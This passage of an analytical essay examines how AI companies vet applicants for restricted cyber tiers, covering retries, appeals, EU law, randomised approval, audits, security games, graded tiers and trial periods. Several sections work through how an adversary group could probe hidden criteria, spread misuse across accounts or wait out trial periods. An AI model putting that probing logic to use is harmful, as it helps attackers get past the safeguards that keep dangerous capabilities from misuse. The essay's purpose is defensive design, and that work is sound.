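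If applicants can keep trying, partial disclosure no longer keeps the adversary out. After one refusal the adversary knows which kind of evidence the company wants, so success costs it $9,000 on average, less than the $10,000 that success is worth. Total secrecy still deters the adversary, but the honest firm now spends $7,500 on average, compared with $3,000 under an open rule. A company that allows retries therefore cannot assume that a vague description of its criteria will bring the benefits Cohen and colleagues found.

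### What honest applicants pay

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, and finds a trade-off between this burden and the accuracy of the institution's decisions. The average doesn't show how unevenly that cost is distributed. If 90 of 100 honest applicants already have the right documents and the other ten must spend $5,000 each, the average burden is only $500.

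Independent researchers are likely to be among those ten. Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest cyber tier, however strong their evidence. A researcher could set up a company and apply for Red Team Access, but a one-person firm would need a recognised credential, because companies without one must have at least two certified testers. People with unusual careers can also be at a disadvantage in background checks. A former US aviation security official told ASIS International that frequent job changes combined with frequent address changes can raise concerns, but many honest freelancers have a history of both.

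Applicants in unsupported countries may have no way to qualify. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. Spence would call a person's country an index, a characteristic they cannot readily change, rather than a signal they can invest in. Better evidence will not help an honest researcher in an unsupported country, but an international group may have a member elsewhere who can apply.

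Several people have posted on OpenAI's forum about being refused. Most of their accounts are unconfirmed, and people whose applications went smoothly have less reason to post, so the posts don't show how often honest applicants fail.

- In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Anthropic had approved them instantly but OpenAI would not. A colleague on the same team did get OpenAI's approval, after a few attempts on different devices.
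- In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the programme since April said their work account could not use the security setting that OpenAI now requires. On OpenAI's advice they opened a personal account, which then failed verification.
- In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user said that they lost access after more than a month because of OpenAI's own technical fault. When they verified again as instructed, OpenAI found them ineligible.

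OpenAI has apologised for the technical fault. Whether it wrongly refused any of these three people is impossible to tell from their posts.

### Contesting a mistake

The forum users complained more about having nobody who could correct an error than about the rules. According to *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, OpenAI told one user by email to contact Support if they thought it had made a mistake, but Support replied that it could not override the result. A staff member told the researcher whose colleague was admitted that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. OpenAI now allows some retries.

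A company can correct many errors without explaining how it screens people. Another user in the thread about failed verification asked OpenAI only to confirm that it had correctly recorded the result of Persona's identity check, and said they did not need to know why they had failed. A yes or no answer would reveal almost nothing useful to an adversary.

A full appeal carries more risk because it also gives adversaries another chance. In the earlier example, the company refused 100 of 1,000 honest applicants and eight of 10 adversaries. If all 108 appealed, and a second reviewer overturned half of the honest applicants' refusals and a tenth of the adversaries', the company would admit 50 more honest customers and, on average, 0.8 more adversaries. That looks like a good trade for many tools. The company could limit the risk further by having the reviewer re-examine only the original evidence,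 so that adversaries can't use an appeal to test a revised application.

Reasons for refusal can follow the same principle as published criteria. If the company tells an applicant that their registration number does not match the public register, an honest firm can fix a typing error, while an adversary learns only that the company checks the register. If the company suspects fraud because of a subtle pattern, it can refuse without describing the pattern to the applicant, and show the pattern to a second reviewer.

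### What the law requires

European law comes closest to giving refused applicants a right to reasons. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

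These rights probably cover only a small part of vetted access. They belong to people, not companies, so a firm refused Red Team Access can't use them. They also depend on how much of the decision is automated, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether a person reviews every individual application. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a failed identity check by a contractor might count even if the AI company makes the final decision.

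The applicant would also have to show that the refusal affected them significantly. Someone who earns a living from security research would have a better argument than a hobbyist, but it is uncertain how a court would treat either.

Even a successful claim would not force a company to publish its fraud checks. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case where a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. If the explanation would expose trade secrets, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

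The EU's AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation, but only for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and access to an AI model is not on the list. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it does not cover access to software. An American refused a place in one of these tiers will therefore depend mostly on whatever review the company chooses to offer.

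## Does randomised vetting help?

Randomised vetting helps more in checking approved accounts than in deciding whom to approve. Approving applicants by lottery makes a company's rule harder to learn, but anyone who can keep applying will eventually be approved. Random audits make persistence riskier, because each extra account or month of use gives the company another chance to catch a group of attackers.

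Chance can enter the process at four points:

| What chance decides | What it hides | What it costs honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets approved | Whether a profile normally passes | Refusals that better evidence could not have prevented |
| Who gets a deeper review | Whether forged evidence fooled the reviewers or merely escaped them | Longer waits and more paperwork for some |
| How long a decision takes | Whether a person took a closer look | Longer waits for nearly everyone |
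| Which approved accounts the company audits | When an account is safe to misuse | Some loss of privacy and occasional questions |

### Why a lottery for approval fails

If a company tosses a coin to decide each application that meets its criteria, an adversary whose profile meets them has a 50% chance of approval on the first try. Over four tries, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%. At the pace Anthropic allows for its lowest cyber tier, four tries would take about a month.

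A harsher lottery can be worse because it favours whoever is more persistent, which will often be the adversary. If the company refuses 90% of qualifying applications at random, an honest applicant who gives up after two attempts has a 19% chance of getting in, while an adversary who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance.

The company can prevent this by drawing once for each verified person and keeping the result. Someone who applies four times then has the same 50% chance as someone who applies once. The result has to be tied to the person rather than to an account or email address, which is easy to replace.

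This still does not stop a group, because four members get four separate draws, which brings the group's chance back to 94%. The company could make one draw for all applicants who share an owner, an address or a credential, but only if it can link them.

A fixed draw is also harder on honest people. Half of those who qualify would be shut out however good their evidence, and there would be no error to correct on appeal. If the company made a new draw every year, honest applicants would get another chance, but so would a patient adversary.

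### How much chance hides

Under a fixed rule that reviewers apply consistently, one application shows whether a profile passes. Under a random rule, a group has to estimate how often it passes. Suppose the group knows that good profiles pass 80% of the time and bad ones 50%, and wants to find out which kind it has. If it accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the number of applications it needs is roughly:

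[1.645 × (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*p* − *q*)]²

Here *p* and *q* are the two pass rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. With pass rates of 80% and 50%, the formula gives about 24 applications. An exact calculation gives nearly the same result. A group that sends 25 applications and concludes that the profile is good if at least 17 pass will be wrong about 5% of the time, whichever pass rate is the true one.

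| Good profile passes | Bad profile passes | Applications needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 |
| 80% | 50% | About 25 |
| 60% | 50% | About 265 |

A group that reassesses the evidence after every decision, and stops once it is strong enough, can use fewer applications. For 80% and 50%, it would need around 15 on average.

This helps the company, but hiding the rule better means breaking it more often. To make the two profiles hard to tell apart, the company has to approve half of the applications with the bad profile and refuse a fifth of those with the good one. By the end of a 25-application experiment, a group with the bad profile would have about a dozen approved accounts, and might not care that it was still unsure of the rule.

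### Making fakes unprofitable

Randomised vetting can also discourage people from faking evidence. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a simple example. Half of the applicants have a qualification, and the other half can fake it at a cost equal to half the value of being approved.

If the screener approves everyone who appears to have the qualification, all the unqualified applicants will fake it. The screener then approves everybody and is right 50% of the time, which is the best any fixed rule can do.

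Now suppose the screener always approves applicants who show the qualification, and approves the others with 50% probability. Faking the qualification raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth exactly what the fake costs, so in this model nobody fakes. The screener is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, so 75% of its decisions are correct.

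A company guarding a dangerous tool could not accept this rule, because it lets in half of the unqualified applicants. But the company could instead approve half of those who show the qualification and none of those who don't. Faking the qualification still raises the chance of approval by only 50 percentage points, so it isn't worthwhile. This rule is also 75% accurate, but it now errs only by refusing qualified applicants.

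This version also fails if applicants can retry. An adversary who uses the same fake credential in two applications, each with its own draw, has a 75% chance of approval at a cost of only half the value of access. To prevent this, the company would have to make only one draw per credential or stop refused applicants from reusing a credential. Braverman and Garg consider only a single decision, so their results do not cover retries.

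Their more general result is about efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing how they look to the screener. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change how they look. Under such a rule, an applicant's chance of approval rises with their apparent qualifications, but never faster than the cost of faking them. The proof assumes that looking less qualified costs nothing and that faking in several small steps never costs less than doing it in one.

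Braverman and Garg also prove that these rules are unstable. Once nobody is faking, the screener can see who is qualified and would do better to approve exactly those people. If applicants expect this, they will start faking again. The screener has the same incentive to abandon any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. A company would therefore have to commit credibly to its rule, for example by letting an auditor confirm that it had followed the random draws.

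Braverman and Garg suggest noisier evidence as an alternative, because a screener that never had the information cannot break a promise to ignore it. In their example, if half of the unqualified applicants look qualified by accident, a fixed rule also reaches 75% accuracy and nobody fakes. Noise can also help when two groups are equally qualified but one can fake more easily. In another of their examples, enough noise makes the decisions equally accurate for both groups. For an AI company, however, this would mean deliberately using a worse test that some adversaries pass by luck.

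Whether a random rule is fair is disputed. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, which a lottery does not guarantee. But a fixed cut-off can accept one applicant and reject another who is almost identical. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed thresholds violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and that a randomised rule can satisfy it under certain conditions.

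### Choosing whom to review more deeply

A company that cannot investigate every applicant thoroughly could choose at random which ones to investigate. Airport police in Los Angeles had a similar problem because they had too few officers to put checkpoints on every road into the airport. They used to open each checkpoint on alternate days, so anyone who watched for a few days could predict which roads would have no checkpoint.

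*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software that replaced this routine. It has chosen the checkpoints at random since August 2007 and has also scheduled dog patrols inside the terminals since November 2007. The software treats the problem as a security game, in which a defender commits to a schedule and an attacker observes it before deciding where to strike. The attacker may learn how often each road has a checkpoint but cannot know which roads will have one tomorrow.

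A small example shows why commitment helps. In each cell, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's:

| | Attacker picks C | Attacker picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Defender picks A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender picks B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the defender does better with A whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and picks C, so the defender gets 2. If the defender commits to tossing a coin between A and B, the attacker can expect 0.5 from C and 1 from D, and so picks D. This switch raises the defender's average payoff to 3.5, even though the attacker knows about the coin.

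The Los Angeles software gives some options a higher chance than others. If two of three possible checkpoints protect much more valuable targets, it might choose that pair 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15%. In simulations, three dog units on a weighted schedule scored better than six on a schedule with equal chances. Those scores depend on the values the researchers and police gave to different attacks. Police have made several arrests at the random checkpoints, typically of people with weapons in their cars, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

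The same reasoning applies to vetting. Suppose an AI company receives 50 applications from new firms and 50 from established ones, and can deeply review only half of the 100. A deep review always exposes an adversary, while an ordinary one never does. Access is worth $40,000 to the adversary, who can set up a new firm for $2,000 or buy an established one for $12,000.

| Company's policy | New firms reviewed deeply | Established firms reviewed deeply | Adversary's best choice | Chance that the adversary passes |
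|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every new firm | 100% | 0% | Buy an established firm | 100% |
| Give everyone an equal chance | 50% | 50% | Set up a new firm | 50% |
| Weight the draw towards new firms | 62% | 38% | Set up a new firm | 38% |

Reviewing only the riskier-looking firms fails completely, because the adversary can afford to look less risky. The weighted draw works best because it reviews new firms as often as possible without making it worthwhile for the adversary to buy an established one. The adversary expects to make $13,200 with a new firm and $12,800 with an established one. If the company reviewed new firms much more often, the adversary would switch to an established firm and be more likely to pass.

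The 38% is for a single attempt. An adversary who made three attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once if the company learned nothing from the failures. But a failed deep review gives the company evidence it can use against later applications.

Random reviews also limit how long a recipe for passing remains useful. If the company deeply reviews a share *r* of applications, an average of (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* applications pass before one gets a deep review. That is nine applications if the company reviews 10%, and 2.3 if it reviews 30%. How much access the company can then take back depends on whether it can find the approved accounts that used the same recipe.

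A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applies randomised vetting to AI access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends vetting the identity and purpose of people who want dual-use capabilities, and compares this to the checks banks make on their customers. The mathematics in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what randomised vetting would use. The paper proposes security games for deciding which training data to audit, how to divide reviewers between areas when testing a model, and which models to use for which tasks. It assumes that attackers can see the defender's schedule, for two reasons that would also apply to vetting: attackers can often learn part of the schedule, and one that works against a well-informed attacker is likely to work against others.

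### How often to check

Deep reviews take time and sometimes go wrong, so a company should not do as many as it can. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution that chooses both how to score applicants and how often to check their claims. Its examples come from lending, education and tax, where an applicant can often choose between faking a feature and honestly improving it.

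In one example, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so someone caught faking ends up 2 units worse off than someone approved. An applicant can earn a real credential for 0.6 or overstate their savings for 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of such lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, which is cheaper than earning the credential. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch comes at 20%:

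(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 20%

An adversary applying to an AI tier may have no honest way to qualify. Their only alternative to faking is then to give up, so faking is worthwhile until its expected downsides total 1, the full value of approval. The detection rate needed to deter them is therefore (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 40%, twice the rate needed for ordinary applicants. If getting caught is no worse than an ordinary refusal, a caught adversary loses only 1 unit, and the company has to detect 80% of fakes. A rate that keeps ordinary applicants from exaggerating may therefore do very little to deter an adversary.

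Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that more checking eventually makes things worse, because some checks wrongly accuse honest people. In their model, the best rate of checking is the lowest one that deters faking. They show that an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone will prefer more frequent checks with milder penalties. A company that permanently bars anyone who fails a check should therefore be quite sure its checks are right.

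### Random delays

A slow decision may suggest to an applicant that a person closely reviewed the application. Suppose ordinary decisions take two days and deep reviews take ten. The company could try to hide the difference by adding a random wait of up to 14 days to every decision. Ordinary decisions would then arrive between days 2 and 16, and deeply reviewed ones between days 10 and 24.

Any decision after day 16 must have involved a deep review, and 57% of decisions on deeply reviewed applications would come that late. The random wait therefore hides fewer than half of the deep reviews, although it adds a week to the average application. Holding every decision until day 10 would hide all of them, while adding eight days to ordinary decisions and none to those that involved a deep review.

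A fixed release date is usually better than a random delay. Both slow down a prober who needs each answer before choosing the next application, but they also delay a hospital that needs help with an attack in progress. Hiding the depth of review is probably not worth that delay in a tier meant for emergencies.

### Auditing approved accounts

An adversary can keep applying until an application is approved, but repeated random audits after approval give the company more chances to detect misuse. Suppose a company audits a random 10% of approved accounts each month, and an audit of a misused account detects the misuse half the time. The company then has a 5% chance of detecting a given misused account each month, and a 46% chance over a year. If a group misuses five accounts, the company has a 95% chance of detecting at least one within a year.

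For audits, the company should make a fresh random draw of accounts each month, even though a fixed draw is better for approvals. If it audited the accounts in turn, anyone who had just been audited would know they were safe until the next round. With fresh draws, they can't use a recent audit to predict when the next one will come.

The company may also want to audit some accounts more often than others. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, shows that auditing accounts in proportion to their risk can be no better than auditing them all equally often. Under proportional auditing, an account 100 times as likely to be misused gets 100 times as many audits.

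Suppose exactly one account belongs to an adversary. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that it is account *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of audits that go to that account. If each audit is a new random draw, the company will need 1 ÷ *q*ᵢ audits on average to reach account *i*. The average number needed to find the adversary is therefore:

*p*₁ ÷ *q*₁ + *p*₂ ÷ *q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ÷ *q*ₙ

The shares must add up to 1, so auditing one account more often means auditing another less. Moving a small share of the audits to account *i* reduces the average in proportion to *p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ². At the best allocation, this reduction must be the same for every account, since otherwise the company could lower the average by moving audits from one account to another. That means *q*ᵢ² is proportional to *p*ᵢ, so *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. An account that is 100 times as risky as another should get 10 times as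 many audits.

If *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ instead, every term in the sum is 1 and the average is *n*, the number of accounts. Equal shares also give *n*. Here is the result for 1,000 accounts, of which ten are 100 times as risky as the rest:

| How the company chooses accounts | Share of audits spent on the ten risky accounts | Average audits needed to find the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | 1% | 1,000 |
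| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 597 |

Auditing in proportion to risk wastes effort by repeatedly auditing the same ten accounts, most or all of which are innocent. In this example, there is about a 50% chance that the adversary is not among those ten, in which case finding the adversary takes almost 2,000 audits.

Press's result depends on each selection ignoring earlier ones. Airport staff may not remember whom they searched last month, but an AI company can easily keep records. If a single audit always gave the right answer about an account, the company could audit the riskiest accounts first and never audit the same one twice. It would then need only about 254 audits on average.

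Repeated draws make more sense for the company because an audit can miss misuse and an innocent account can turn bad later. Press also calculates that, when checks sometimes fail, each account's share of audits should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its risk to the chance of detection. If an audit is only a quarter as likely to reveal misuse in one account as in an equally risky one, perhaps because the company keeps less of its data, that account should get twice as many audits. The less reliable the checks, the closer this method comes to the best possible one.

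The square-root rule also does not apply to a single decision. If a company has only one chance to review an application and knows each applicant's true risk, it will catch the most adversaries by reviewing the riskiest applicants. Press also treats those risks as fixed, but an adversary who knows which accounts get fewer audits may try to obtain one of them. A company that expects this should set its audit rates using a security game, which accounts for how the adversary would respond to them.

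### A fast lane without a guarantee

Members of TSA PreCheck, the US government's trusted-traveller programme, usually keep their shoes on and their laptops in their bags at airport security. But the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014) explains that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may select members at random for fuller screening even after admitting them, to deter people from exploiting the faster lanes. The TSA tells travellers that it doesn't guarantee anyone expedited screening.

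The TSA has applied the same idea to passengers who are not PreCheck members but whom its software rates as low-risk for a particular flight. In testimony to Congress, Grover (2015), in *Aviation Security*, described a "random exclusion factor" that sends some of them to standard screening anyway. The agency excludes people more often if their data suggest a higher risk. A group of attackers could use trial flights to find which of them usually gets expedited screening, but could not be certain that person would get it on the day of an attack. If the exclusion rate is 20%, probing cannot bring the chance of standard screening below 20%. The random searches in *Carnival Booth* similarly caught some attackers whom the profile never flagged.

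The agency also used random selection to relax screening. Under a process called Managed Inclusion, officers sent randomly chosen passengers into the fast lane although the agency had not rated them low-risk in advance. This was partly to fill lanes that would otherwise have been half empty. Dogs or swabs for explosives provided some protection, as did officers trained to watch for suspicious behaviour. Grover reported that the agency had tested these layers separately but had not tested the process as a whole. Skift's *As PreCheck Hits Its Stride, TSA Dials Back on Randoms* (2015) reported soon afterwards that the agency was reducing these random admissions.

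Random exclusion suits a vetted AI tier better than random admission. Random admission would give a dangerous capability to people the company had not vetted, and most AI companies have no unused capacity to fill. With random exclusion, a company could tell approved customers that it will hold a few of their most sensitive requests, chosen at random, until a person has reviewed them.

Random holds would disrupt honest customers more than random airport searches, which delay a traveller by a few minutes. Suppose the company holds a random 5% of requests to write an exploit. An adversary who needs 20 such requests would have only a 36% chance of finishing without a hold. But a security team that makes 20 such requests a day would average one hold a day, perhaps while someone was attacking its systems. The company could instead review the same sample afterwards, which would delay nobody but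 might come too late to prevent harm.

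## Do graded decisions give away less than a yes or no?

A graded decision usually gives away more information than a yes or no, but it can still be safer because most adversaries who get in reach only a lower level of access. It is safer only if that lower level is worth much less to them than full access, and if the company vets more strictly for full access than it would with a single tier. Both conditions are easier to meet in cybersecurity than in biology, where one answer may be enough to cause harm.

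### Forms of graded decision

A company can grade access in at least five ways, and can combine them:

| Form | What the company varies | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Several tiers | Which refusals it lifts, or which model it offers | The tier |
| Approval for named tasks or systems | What the customer may use the model for | The approved list |
| Provisional access | How long a new customer stays at a lower level | Each increase |
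| Usage cap | How many requests or users it allows | The cap |
| Continuous risk score | How strict the safeguards are for each account | Refusals and delays, but not necessarily the score |

Two tiers of access may offer the same model or different ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A jailbreak that defeated Fable's safeguards could therefore give a public user much of what Mythos offers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Cyber extra training in security work, so a jailbreak of its general model would not provide the benefit of that training.

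### Hiding the grade

A company can grade its decisions without giving applicants graded feedback. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100, refuses anyone below 50 and approves the rest, but reviews the work of those below 70 every week. It sorts applicants into three groups, but if it tells them only whether they got in, they see two outcomes. A company that only approves or refuses applicants would reveal far more about its rule if it told a refused applicant that they scored 68 and needed 70.

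Users can usually discover their tier anyway by sending a request that only a higher tier permits. A refusal could be due to the tier, the model or a mistake by the safeguards. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows, and OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6 Astra. However, a few more requests would usually reveal the cause.

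A risk score is easier to hide than a yes or no, but only if the company doesn't tighten safeguards straight after a suspicious request, which would show the user which request caused the change. If the company instead adjusts safeguards once a week and the user has sent 200 requests since the last change, any of the 200 could be responsible. An adversary could then have looser safeguards for up to a week, so the company would still have to block the most dangerous requests immediately. Honest users would also see their access change without knowing why.

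### How much each outcome reveals

Information theory measures what an outcome reveals in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average information per decision is at most:

−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

| What the applicant may see | Most information per decision, on average |
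|---|---|
| Approved 50%, refused 50% | 1 bit |
| Approved 10%, refused 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Full access 2%, lower level 25%, refused 73% | 0.94 bits |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 2 bits |
| An exact score with 100 equally likely values | 6.6 bits |

A yes or no never reveals more than one bit, and it reveals less when the company refuses nearly everyone, because a refusal is then expected. Inconsistent reviewers add noise, so the figures are upper limits.

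An exact score on a 100-point scale can reveal about as much as seven yes-or-no answers. A group would also need seven applications to find a cut-off on that scale by repeatedly halving the range, as in the earlier example of account age.

A visible score also shows whether each change helped. Take an applicant who scores 40 and needs 70. An old account would add 15 points and a security employer 20. With yes-or-no answers, the group sees refusals for the original applicant, for one with the old account (55 points) and for one with the employer (60 points), and may well conclude that neither feature matters. If it could see the scores, the group could work out from the same three applications that both features together reach 75.

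Tiers can act as a rough score of how much of an application was right. Suppose there are ten kinds of evidence, the company wants a particular three, and the group can include only three per application. If the company approves only the right set, the group needs about 60 applications on average to find it among the 120 possible sets. But if the company grants one tier for each right piece of evidence, the group can submit each kind alone and then submit the three that worked together, which takes at most 11 applications.

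The company can avoid much of this by asking for different kinds of evidence at different tiers, instead of more of the same kind. If the lower tier depends on a person's identity and the higher one on an accreditation, a group that reaches the lower tier has learned almost nothing about the accreditation. Anthropic's tiers partly follow this pattern, because Red Team Access requires professional evidence that Defense Access does not.

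### When the smaller prize makes up for it

Consider an invented capability that is worth 100 units to an adversary. With a single tier, the company approves 10% of adversaries. With two levels, it lets 25% into a lower level worth 10 units and only 2% into the full level:

| Design | Chance of lower level | Chance of full level | Adversary's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tier | None | 10% | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
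| Two levels | 25% | 2% | 0.25 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.5 |

The two-level design reveals about twice as much information per application as a yes or no (0.94 bits against 0.47), but an adversary can expect to gain less than half as much from it. An operator who only counted approved adversaries would think they gain more, since 27% get some access under this design.

Most of the benefit comes from the fall in full approvals from 10% to 2%. The company can be that strict because honest applicants who fall short still get something useful. If it added a lower level and left its standard for full access unchanged, the adversary's expected gain would rise from 10 to 12.5.

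The advantage also disappears if the lower level is too valuable. If it is worth 32 units instead of 10, the adversary does equally well under both designs (0.25 × 32 + 2 = 10), and above 32 the single tier is safer. The group also does better than on its first attempt at the single tier if what it learns at the lower level raises its chance of full access from 2% to more than 7.5%.

Repeated attempts alone do not reverse the result. If a group makes ten independent attempts and learns nothing from them, it has a 65% chance of full access under the single tier and an 18% chance under the two-level design. The two-level design also gives it a 96% chance of getting at least the lower level, but its expected gain, counting only the best access it obtains, is 26 units, compared with 65 under the single tier.

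It is hard to say whether a real lower tier is worth 10% or 32% of the full one, and it depends on the task. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for one set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a system. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. By that measure, an adversary with only Blue access gains almost nothing.

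But OpenAI also ran a harder test, ExploitBench, in which an agent has to turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. In the standard version, Sol with Blue access did better than the specialised model. Someone who can pass off their work as checking a known flaw may therefore get a great deal of help from the lower tier. Both results are from August, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, but the problem is general, because a low average completion rate can hide a high rate on the one task an adversary cares about.

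### Approval for named tasks

A company can also approve an applicant for particular work. Under OpenAI's terms for using its general models in biology, customers may do only the research described in their approved application. They must report material changes to what they submitted, and OpenAI can set new conditions for continued access. A customer could still ask about something else, but a laboratory approved to study crop diseases would stand out if it began asking about human ones.

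Anthropic limits who benefits from access as well as what they do with it. Organisations with Red Team Access can add only people on the team they named in the application. When a security firm uses the models for a client under a managed service, the client receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. OpenAI requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API to connect from approved network addresses, which should make it harder to share access with someone elsewhere.

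The company could make approval for named systems stronger still by enforcing it with software. The software would let the model attack only servers that the customer had shown they controlled, for instance by placing a code on them. A thief would then have to control the target before the model would help to break into it. But if the user can copy an exploit, they can run it against another server without the model.

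Judging tasks separately gives away more than judging them together. An applicant who lists ten tasks and gets ten answers could see any of 1,024 results, so one application can reveal up to ten bits. A company could prevent this by accepting or refusing the whole list, but a hospital with one unacceptable item would then lose the other nine. A limit of two or three tasks per application is probably a better compromise, although it means more paperwork for honest applicants.

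### Caps and trial periods

Usage caps and provisional access both work by slowing misuse. Suppose an adversary needs 500 requests for a job, and the company has a 2% chance each day of noticing the misuse. Without a cap, the adversary finishes in a day and has a 98% chance of escaping notice. With a cap of 20 requests a day, the job takes 25 days and the chance of escaping notice falls to 60%.

Spreading the work over five accounts would shorten the job from 25 days to five, but the chance that the company notices nothing would still be 60%, because five accounts used for five days give it as many chances to notice something as one account used for 25 days. If the group lost one account, it would lose only a fifth of its capacity. But if the company could link the accounts, noticing one would expose all five.

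Provisional access starts new customers at a lower level and widens it as they build up a good record. A staged release extends a programme to more customers, rather than promoting individual customers for good behaviour. For example, The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI was giving the model to selected Red customers first and would extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both require separate approval for a higher tier, and neither describes a trial period after which access widens automatically.

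A trial period forces an adversary to pay for an account, keep up a false identity and behave well before getting full access. Whether they will do this depends on their patience. In this invented example, full access is worth $30,000 today and keeping up the identity costs $2,000 a month. The value of access falls by 1% a month for a government and by 10% a month for a criminal group, because the group's targets fix their flaws and its members may be arrested.

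| Length of trial | Criminal group's net gain | Government's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 months | $15,900 | $23,100 |
| 6 months | $3,900 | $16,200 |
| 9 months | −$6,400 | $9,400 |

An eight-month trial would deter the criminals, but deterring the government would take 14 months. Few honest security teams would accept a trial that long, and both figures rest on the assumption that the adversary gains nothing from the lower level of access during the trial.

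The timetable can also be uncertain. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to testers and then through Blue, but in late November Blue users still had the model with its standard safeguards. This uncertainty makes waiting less attractive to an adversary, but also to a hospital that needs to plan its defences.

A clean record during a trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose half of all adversaries misuse their access during the trial and the company detects half of those. Three-quarters of adversaries would then finish with a clean record. In the earlier example, with two adversaries among 902 approved users, an average of 1.5 adversaries would remain. If every adversary knew about the trial and waited, both would remain, and the company might trust them more than it did at the start.

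A company would learn more about a customer from useful work than from an absence of trouble. Reporting real flaws to software makers, for example, takes effort and helps other people. This signal may be getting weaker, though, because AI can now find flaws in bulk. The Indian Express reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. An adversary on a trial might use the model to build a good record with little effort, though this would at least get some real flaws fixed.

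A patient adversary will wait until their access widens, so it makes sense to watch an account more closely in the weeks just after a promotion. If a company relaxes its monitoring and its safeguards on the same day, the adversary can misuse the wider access with less chance of being caught.

### A lower tier while the higher one waits

Anthropic grants a lower tier while it reviews an application for a higher one, which helps honest applicants. A company recovering from a break-in can start analysing the malware within days, even if it needs the higher tier to test its repairs.

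The early grant also helps a probing group work out which part of its application failed. After a plain refusal, the group cannot tell whether the company doubted the applicant's identity or their professional evidence. If the company grants the lower tier and then refuses the higher one, the identity probably passed and the professional evidence probably did not. The group can then keep the identity and change the evidence. It also still has a working account at the lower tier.

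Granting the lower tier automatically while the higher one is under review gives a prober little extra information, because they could learn the same thing by applying for the lower tier first and the higher one afterwards. The automatic grant saves them one application and a few days. If a company already offers both tiers, withholding the lower one during the review would therefore inconvenience honest applicants and add little secrecy. It would be more useful to ensure that the higher-tier review doesn't treat lower-tier approval as evidence of trustworthiness.

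### Which capabilities can a company divide?

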